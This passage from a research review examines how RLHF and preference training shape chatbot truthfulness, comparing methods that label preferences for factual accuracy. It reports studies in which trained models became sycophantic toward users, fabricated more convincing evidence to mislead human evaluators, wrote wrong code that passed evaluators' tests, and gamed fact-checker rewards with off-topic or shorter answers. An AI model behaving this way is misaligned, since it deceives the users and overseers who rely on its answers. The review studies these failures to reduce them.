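In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make chatbots sound either authoritative or cautious. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Cautious answers had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, but the crowdworkers thought they had more. The researchers concede that they weren't strictly unbiased judges.

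Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises scores. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They call this evidence preliminary, and it compares different models rather than one model before and after RLHF.

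### Programmers who could run the code

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave raters better tools. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, and 77% were wordier than the human answers. That error rate is now out of date, but the study also tested how well people spot errors.

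Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They could search the web, and all of them ran some of the code. They still failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer.

The participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in the other 35% of cases, and 77% of those answers were wrong. This means they chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27 of every 100 comparisons. If a developer used these comparisons as preference pairs, the reward model would learn from those choices too.

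The study is small, with 56 pairs of ratings, so the 77% describes only about 20 choices. It also doesn't show that participants were drawn to wrong answers, because if most of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong, most of the ones they preferred would be too. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between a participant's expertise and overlooking errors, but with 12 participants, only a very strong link would have been significant.

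### A slight preference for length becomes a strong one

The third step is easiest to measure for length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs and then used them for RLHF on versions of Llama-7B:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human labelers | Votes on Stack Exchange | Generated automatically |
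| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In the WebGPT column, a small bias toward longer answers grew during training. Raters preferred the longer answer in only slightly more than half of the pairs, but length strongly predicted the reward model's score. After RLHF, the chatbot's answers were more than twice as long, and almost all the gain in reward came from the extra length.

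Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason when they tracked the reward models' predictions during training. Most pairs were hard to learn from, and predictions on them stayed low-confidence. The models made high-confidence predictions on a small set of easy pairs, and in most of those the preferred answer was longer. When a high-confidence prediction was wrong, the model had usually given the longer answer the higher score.

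Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Chatbots trained this way beat the pre-RLHF model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while those trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may have been biased toward longer answers. That bias can't fully explain the results, though, because the longest of eight answers from the pre-RLHF model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length must have also changed the answers in other ways that raised their win rates.

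Singhal and colleagues' result shows that a reward model can turn a weak, superficial cue such as length into its main criterion. The previous section described a bias towards another such cue, high stated confidence. Singhal and colleagues didn't count false statements, though, and length itself isn't an error, since a longer answer may be more useful.

The bias toward longer answers can sometimes be removed. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting chatbot's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them to those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than chance.

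### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they appear to want to hear, at the expense of truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five chatbots tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. After a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often analyzed the poem as that poet's work, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

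To test whether preference data could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the labeler had preferred. It was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

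Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the labelers preferred, though not always the best. But the labelers also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The labelers thus rewarded both agreement and truth, which a chatbot can often provide together.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further. It examined three datasets, including the one from Anthropic, and took account of whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. So labelers don't always reward flattery, and the pressure to agree depends on the subject, the user and the instructions labelers receive.

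Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user with replies that corrected the user. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

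These percentages are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Sharma and colleagues chose each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates for its high score. The crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, so they had no reason to feel flattered. Their wrong choices therefore show how persuasive a false explanation can be. Encouragingly, explanations helped the truthful replies, which means a chatbot can earn a higher score by correcting users well.

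### When optimization spreads a cue

A reward model may have learned a cue without RLHF making that cue more common. For the best policy under the RLHF objective from the first section, let $S$ be the share of answers to a prompt that are sycophantic, and let $\bar r_s$ and $\bar r_o$ be the average scores of the sycophantic answers and the other answers. Then

$$\frac{dS}{d(1/\beta)} = S(1-S)\,(\bar r_s - \bar r_o)$$

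Optimizing harder means lowering $\beta$. This increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers score higher on average and reduces it if they score lower. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies such conditions and links biases in preference data to changes in the trained model's behavior.

A small bonus for a cue can make it much more common in a chatbot's answers, as the previous section showed for stated confidence, but a penalty can cancel the effect. Suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user earns 0.24 points, which corresponds to about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, but that the answer loses 0.3 points for being wrong. If the chatbot agrees half the time at first and $\beta$ is 0.1, training lowers that share to 35%. Without the penalty, training would raise it to 92%. Training therefore makes agreement more common only if the reward for it exceeds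 the penalty for the error, and a labeler who doesn't notice the error can't penalize it.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing answers for Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. They had a model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This made the selected answers less likely to change to match the user's belief or repeat the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to their tastes. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed too.

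### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues gave models two tasks before and after RLHF, and measured how often the models' answers were correct and how often human evaluators judged them correct.

In the first task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage from a dataset called QuALITY and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, the model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators judged 250 questions for each task, earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had produced the answer.

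For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

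| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses their results, reports that correctness changed by −1.8 in the case where approval rose by 9.4. The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares how convincing the errors were. In the first column, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, where random guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time.

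When answering questions about the passages, the models made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence they made up afterward was more believable. One model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Before RLHF, the model's answers sometimes started by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

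After RLHF, wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Some passed all the tests that an evaluator wrote but failed most of the official ones. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made its mistake easy to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

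### What the experiment establishes about deployed chatbots

These results are weak evidence of how often today's chatbots mislead people. The models dated from 2023, had about 7 billion parameters, and each learned a single task. The time limit for the passages was also severe. Reading all of a 5,000-token passage, or roughly 3,750 words, in three minutes would require a speed of 1,250 words a minute. People who use a chatbot in a hurry may check its answers no more carefully, but a professional labeler could have much longer.

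The reward ignored the harder tests, which makes the programming result less surprising. Wen and colleagues defend this reward rule by showing that it matched evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as two evaluators matched each other (0.63). But a model can exploit a fixed rule thousands of times, whereas a labeler might eventually notice the trick.

A more serious objection is about the experiment's code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one setting and repeated the experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

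One failed replication doesn't refute all three results, but it makes them much weaker evidence. Until somebody repeats the other settings with corrected code, the table is best read as an illustration of how the chain could work. Hosking's and Kabir's findings about raters don't depend on this code.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case in a deployed chatbot is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

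In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click under an answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

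Human approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

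OpenAI's explanation partly supports the argument, because users rewarded agreeable answers and the model became more agreeable. But the main reward signal had restrained sycophancy, so rewards don't always encourage it. OpenAI doesn't specify what that signal was. It also calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it removed one change at a time, so the thumbs-up data probably contributed, but this isn't proven. The users who clicked the buttons were also the ones being flattered, unlike labelers, who compare answers to other people's questions.

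### Sycophancy in newer chatbots

Later tests still find sycophancy, though they define it differently. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which users made simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X". Models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models complied with illogical medical requests 100% of the time in the worst case.

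*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports results for a current model from Anthropic's own automated audit, which looks for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77, over about 4,000 test conversations each. These scores are low, but Anthropic published no margin of error with them. They also can't be compared with the 63.7%, because the audit doesn't test whether a chatbot gives up a right answer under pressure.

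Tests of sycophancy can mislead. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) warns that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a statement can substantially change the sycophancy measured. It also warns that many tests rely on an automated judge that nobody has compared with human opinion. The paper cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer 46% of the time.

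A chatbot can also change its answer without conceding to the user. If it gives one date 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, as in the church example in the previous section, two people who ask it separately will get different answers 48% of the time, even if neither applies any pressure. A fair test therefore needs a control. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests 11 models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, pairs each conversation with another that differs only in what the user says. Any extra changes in the first conversation can then be attributed to the user's words.

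### Helping raters, or replacing them

The argument depends on raters being rushed or working alone, and a developer can change both conditions. Groups with no time limit can judge the QuALITY questions well enough to produce an answer key. The official answers in Wen and colleagues' data came from groups of three to five people working this way. Search and a place to run code should help too, but Kabir's participants had both and still missed 39% of wrong answers. Raters probably also need time and a reason to check every claim with these tools.

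Taking a majority vote among several raters reduces random mistakes, but it makes errors more likely when most raters are inclined to make the same mistake. Suppose that each rater has a 30% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, independently of the others. A majority of five will accept it 16% of the time. If the answer is so convincing that each rater has a 70% chance of accepting it, the majority will accept it 84% of the time.

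An AI system can also help the rater by pointing out possible errors, writing test cases, or arguing against the answer in a debate. For example, McAleese and colleagues (2024) used language models as critics to help people catch bugs in code. Such help addresses the first step directly, because a rater who knows where to look has less to check. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on these methods hasn't tested them on subtle errors that look correct, the kind that matters here. A critic can also invent a flaw in a good answer, and if its own training rewarded convincing criticism, it has the same problem as the chatbot.

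Developers can also adjust the reward model. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Claude 2's reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers, though it was still much worse than a perfect judge of truth would have been. A more thorough approach is to correct the preference labels for truth.

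When a program can check the answer, developers can leave raters out of the reward. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward for full correctness, which for programming meant passing every official test. Correctness rose this time, and evaluators mistook the models' wrong answers for correct ones far less often than after training on the original rewards. The evaluators' confidence in their verdicts on programs also became better calibrated. On the passages, however, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the models' arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

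The size of this difference is uncertain because it comes from the same disputed experiment, which used 160 questions per task. Both programming rewards were automatic, so they differed in how much the tests covered. The full set had an average of 34 tests per problem.

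## Training on preferences that are labelled for truth

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for developers who used its language models. The post that announced the change, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says that InstructGPT makes up facts less often than GPT-3. A copy of the post's results table also covers the version that had been through SFT but not RLHF. OpenAI gives these figures:

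| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information, on tasks that should use only the user's text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

(The 21% given earlier for InstructGPT comes from the research paper. The models OpenAI released came from a slightly different training method, which may explain the gap.)

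InstructGPT made up information far less often than GPT-3, but that improvement came from SFT, which cut the rate to 7.8%. RLHF then more than doubled the rate. Measuring the effect of RLHF therefore requires comparing InstructGPT with the SFT version, not with GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, SFT didn't improve the score and RLHF doubled it, so preference training reduced one kind of false statement and increased another.

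InstructGPT's results don't show what happens when labellers choose answers for their accuracy. Its labellers put helpfulness first during training, and Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness first only in the final evaluation. Summaries, questions about a supplied text and extraction tasks made up less than 9% of the prompts in the preference data, so few comparisons could have taught the model to stick to a text.

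The labelers had instructions to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result. Rewarding a model for sounding humble can therefore teach it to sound cautious without teaching it when caution makes sense.

### Ranking answers by their supported claims

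Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, replaced the human labeler with an automatic fact-checker called FactScore. For biographies, the method works like this:

1. A model writes ten short biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into separate claims.
3. A small model trained for fact-checking compares each claim with the person's Wikipedia article.
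4. Each biography's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.
5. In every pair of biographies with different scores, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs.
6. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and has a model answer it 20 times. The share of answers that agree with the most common one replaces the fact-check.

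These are the average numbers of true and false claims per answer for versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Biographies, true / false | Medical answers, true / false |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Meta's own chat version, with RLHF | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| DPO on pairs checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by the model's consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

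Training on preference pairs checked against Wikipedia cut the number of false claims in biographies by more than half compared with supervised fine-tuning. The number of true claims rose, so the model wasn't only making fewer claims. The share of claims that were false was 58% lower than for Meta's chat version in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers.

The method helped less when Tian and colleagues applied it to the chat version. False claims in biographies fell from 6.4 to 4.1, but in medical answers they fell only from 5.5 to 5.3. This matters because most users talk to models already trained with RLHF.

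Tian and colleagues used FactScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, so the model could have learned to score well on FactScore instead of getting facts right. To check, they paid people to compare answers from the older Llama 1 with Wikipedia. The human counts confirmed the improvement, but FactScore overstated the gain in medicine. In biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% by the human count and from 67% to 92% by FactScore. In medical answers, it rose by 18 points by the human count and 27 by FactScore.

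The training also changed the writing. GPT-4 rated the fact-trained Llama 2 less conversational than the SFT version on about two thirds of 32 questions, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

### When truer examples make a model less truthful

A developer might expect even better results from pairs whose preferred answers come from a more accurate source. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They gave one copy of the model a search tool, which made its biographies more accurate, and used those biographies to train another copy that had no search tool:

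| Model | Claims supported | True / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Base model with search | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on the base model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with search | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FactScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with search preferred to own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

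In the last row, the preferred answers were generally more accurate than the rejected ones, yet the trained model made about 60% more false claims than the base model. Lin and colleagues think the biographies written with search contained facts that the model didn't know, so it learned to write in similar detail but made the details up. This is the village-church problem from the first section, but with preference pairs instead of example answers.

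The preferred answer should therefore be true, and the model should be able to produce it from what it has already learned. Ranking the model's own answers makes the second condition more likely to be met, because the model generated all of them.

Biographies are an easy case in another way, because accuracy is nearly all that matters in them. A chatbot also gets requests such as "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon," for which a fact-checker's score would be useless. FLAME, the method that Lin and colleagues built from these findings, first asks a language model whether a prompt needs a factual answer. The two training stages then treat the prompts differently:

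- **In SFT**, prompts that need no facts keep their human-written answers. For factual prompts, the base model writes the example answers itself, after seeing human answers to five similar prompts.
- **In DPO**, all prompts supply ordinary preference pairs, which the SFT model judges for how well the answers follow the instructions. Factual prompts supply an additional pair, made of the answers with the highest and lowest shares of supported claims.

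Llama 2 70B trained with FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on FactScore for biographies than the same model trained with standard SFT and DPO. A GPT-4 judge preferred its answers on general instructions 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't make the model worse at following instructions. Lin and colleagues report that separating the factual prompts was the key to this result.

### Flipping pairs that reward a falsehood

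Developers who already have a large set of preference pairs may prefer to repair it. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, do this with a method called F-DPO. Each answer gets a label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer has a hallucination and the rejected one doesn't, F-DPO swaps them. The model then trains on this loss:

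$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\Big], \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer $y_w$ and away from the rejected answer $y_l$. The difference $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$ is 1 if only the rejected answer has a hallucination and 0 if the two labels match. When $\Delta h$ is 0, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. The developer chooses the margin $\lambda$, and Chaduvula and colleagues used 100.

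Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a labeler prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to "Canberra." The labels are $h_w = 1$ and $h_l = 0$, so $\Delta h = -1$ and F-DPO swaps the answers. "Canberra" is now the preferred answer and $\Delta h = 1$.

At the start of training, $m = 0$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on the swapped pair is $-\log\sigma(-10)$, or about 10, compared with 0.69 without the margin. How strongly the pair pulls on the model depends on $1 - \sigma(\beta(m - \lambda\Delta h))$:

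| Shift towards "Canberra" ($m$) | Pull without the margin | Pull with $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

Without the margin, the pull fades once the model has shifted well towards the right answer, but with it, the pull stays near full strength until $m$ approaches 100. The fading also stops DPO from moving a model too far from its starting point, so a large margin weakens that restraint. The pull can't exceed 1, which would explain why Chaduvula and colleagues saw diminishing returns above $\lambda = 100$.

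They started from about 80,000 public preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label the answers. They also had a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers to create more pairs with one true and one false answer. The final set had 45,000 pairs, including 20,000 in which only the rejected answer had a hallucination.

For the test, GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate here is the share of all test answers that scored below 5:

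| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models, which fits the earlier evidence that raters often reward convincing errors. F-DPO produced a lower rate than standard DPO in all seven models and a lower rate than the starting model in six, but Gemma-2-2B's rate rose slightly from its starting point. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that each was measured on about 500 test answers. If so, Gemma-2-9B improved on its starting model by only two answers.

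The margin lowered the rate more than flipping did. On Qwen3-8B, standard DPO's rate was 30.2%. Flipping alone lowered it to 28.0%, the margin alone to 15.0%, and the two together to 8.4%.

The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, but this drop may not be entirely due to better factual accuracy. GPT-4o-mini also judged 49.2% of the starting model's answers on this test unhelpful or incomplete, compared with 12.4% after F-DPO, so the starting model may have handled these prompts badly in general. On AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 prompts, its hallucination rate was only 1.7% before F-DPO and rose to 3.0% afterward.

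The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also scores factuality rather broadly. It gave 1 out of 10 to a model trained with standard DPO that went along with a request to help break an agency's encryption, and 9 to the F-DPO model, which refused. If the test contains such prompts, some of the improvement is in refusing harmful requests.

### Reinforcement learning for long answers

Reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, so it needs a fast checker. VeriScore, which extracts claims and looks for evidence with Google Search, took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, got this down to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, with this reward:

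$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + a\log(1+F) + b\,B$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims in the answer and $T$ is the total number of claims. $B$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

Chen and colleagues added the relevance term after an early version of the model scored well on the other terms with largely off-topic answers. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave a long list of facts about immigration law. The checker approved nearly everything in the answer, although little of it was about Wildes.

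The effect of each term shows up clearly when they train the model with different combinations. These are averages over six sets of questions:

| What the reward covers | Claims supported | Supported / unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
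| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

The judge liked one model least even though it had the highest accuracy and the second-highest number of true claims. Anyone who saw only the fact-checker's results would have chosen this model. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. They rewarded their main model for accuracy and relevance, but not for detail.

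Training the model with SFT and DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore gave almost the same accuracy (67.8%), but the judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning for accuracy alone raised that share to 43.5%, and adding the relevance term to the reward raised it to 54.4%. Most of the advantage over DPO therefore came from the relevance term, not from the switch to reinforcement learning.

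### Scoring higher without knowing more

A model can also get a better score from a fact-checker by saying less, which is easier than adding irrelevant facts. A biography that claims only that "Yo-Yo Ma is a musician" is 100% accurate, while one with 18 true claims out of 20 is 90% accurate but far more useful.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Meta. The researchers trained models to decide whether posts break a policy and to explain the decision, but rewarded only the decision. The explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors fell too, but mainly because shorter explanations contain fewer claims that can be wrong. These models aren't chatbots, but a chatbot's error count could fall for the same reason.

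Two parts of Chen and colleagues' method help keep the model from favouring short answers. For DPO, they used only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than about 10%, so that the model couldn't learn that shorter is better. In reinforcement learning, the "+1" in the denominator of the accuracy term lowers the reward most for answers with few claims, although they added it only to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with one claim, which is true, gets 1/2, while an answer with 18 true claims out of 20 gets 18/21, or 0.86. This may be why the model gave more detail even when the reward covered only accuracy.

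Unfortunately, the same term gives a model little incentive to abstain. "I don't know" contains no claims, so it earns 0 for accuracy, the same as an answer in which every claim is false.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with short answers by rewarding coverage, the share of all relevant facts that an answer includes. If there are 20 relevant facts, the one-claim biography covers 5% and the longer one covers 90%. Nobody has a complete list of relevant facts for every question, so the method uses a checklist of correct facts that the base model has shown it can state. The checklist also avoids the problem that Lin and colleagues found, because the model isn't rewarded for facts it doesn't know.

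FLAME guards against answers that miss the point by discarding a factual pair if its two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instructions. F-DPO still learns from ordinary preferences when both answers have the same factuality label. Tian and colleagues counted only relevant facts in their medical test, but they did not consider relevance when choosing their training pairs.

A model can also learn to exploit the fact-checker's mistakes, for example by making claims so vague that almost any source supports them. Using a different checker at test time can expose this but won't prevent it. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels its training data with one checker and adds FactScore for the test. The method also treats the sentences within an answer separately. If a preferred answer has nine true sentences and one false one, ordinary DPO makes all ten more likely, while Mask-DPO gives the false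 one less weight.

A model can reach the right answer through false reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) therefore checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence and combines the result with a reward for the right final answer. This works for questions that come with evidence and a known answer, but most requests to a chatbot have neither.

### How much the results say about current chatbots

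Every model in these truth-labelling experiments was far from the frontier. Tian and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues one with 8 billion, and Chaduvula and colleagues models with 1 to 14 billion. FLAME's 70-billion-parameter model was the largest, but it dates from 2023. A bigger model has learned more facts, so training that favors true answers might help it more, but it might also be better at finding gaps in a checker.

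The studies differ in how independent their graders were:

| Study | Chose or scored the training answers | Graded the test | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | FactScore | FactScore | Yes, with large gains |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | On a sample, correlation of 0.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | VeriScore run on Llama 3.3; Llama 3.1 for relevance | Original VeriScore; GPT-4o for relevance | None |

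Chen and colleagues changed the models behind the checker, but both versions follow the same procedure and search the same web, so they may make the same mistakes. The human check by Tian and colleagues is the most convincing evidence that such training makes answers more accurate, even though their models are the oldest.

The evidence on new topics is encouraging but limited. Tian and colleagues asked about people and medical conditions that weren't in the training data, but they used the same types of question. Chen and colleagues' model improved on all six of their question sets. They had used sample questions from one set, LongFact, to generate the training prompts. On Biography, which they hadn't used this way, the share of supported claims still rose from 25.9% to 47.1%.

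One F-DPO result doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's grading. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. But choosing a true answer from a list is easier than writing one. On AlpacaEval, where the models wrote their own answers, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate in four models and raised it in three, mostly by small amounts.

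None of these studies compares two versions of a frontier chatbot that differ only in whether the preference data reward truth. OpenAI and its competitors may well use such data, but they haven't disclosed enough about training to show how much of the recent progress on factual tests comes from it. Better pretraining, search and rewards for abstaining could all produce similar gains.

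## How slow the code is that chatbots write

Training a chatbot to prefer true statements does nothing for slow code, because a slow program needn't contain a false statement. Code that looks right can fail in three ways:

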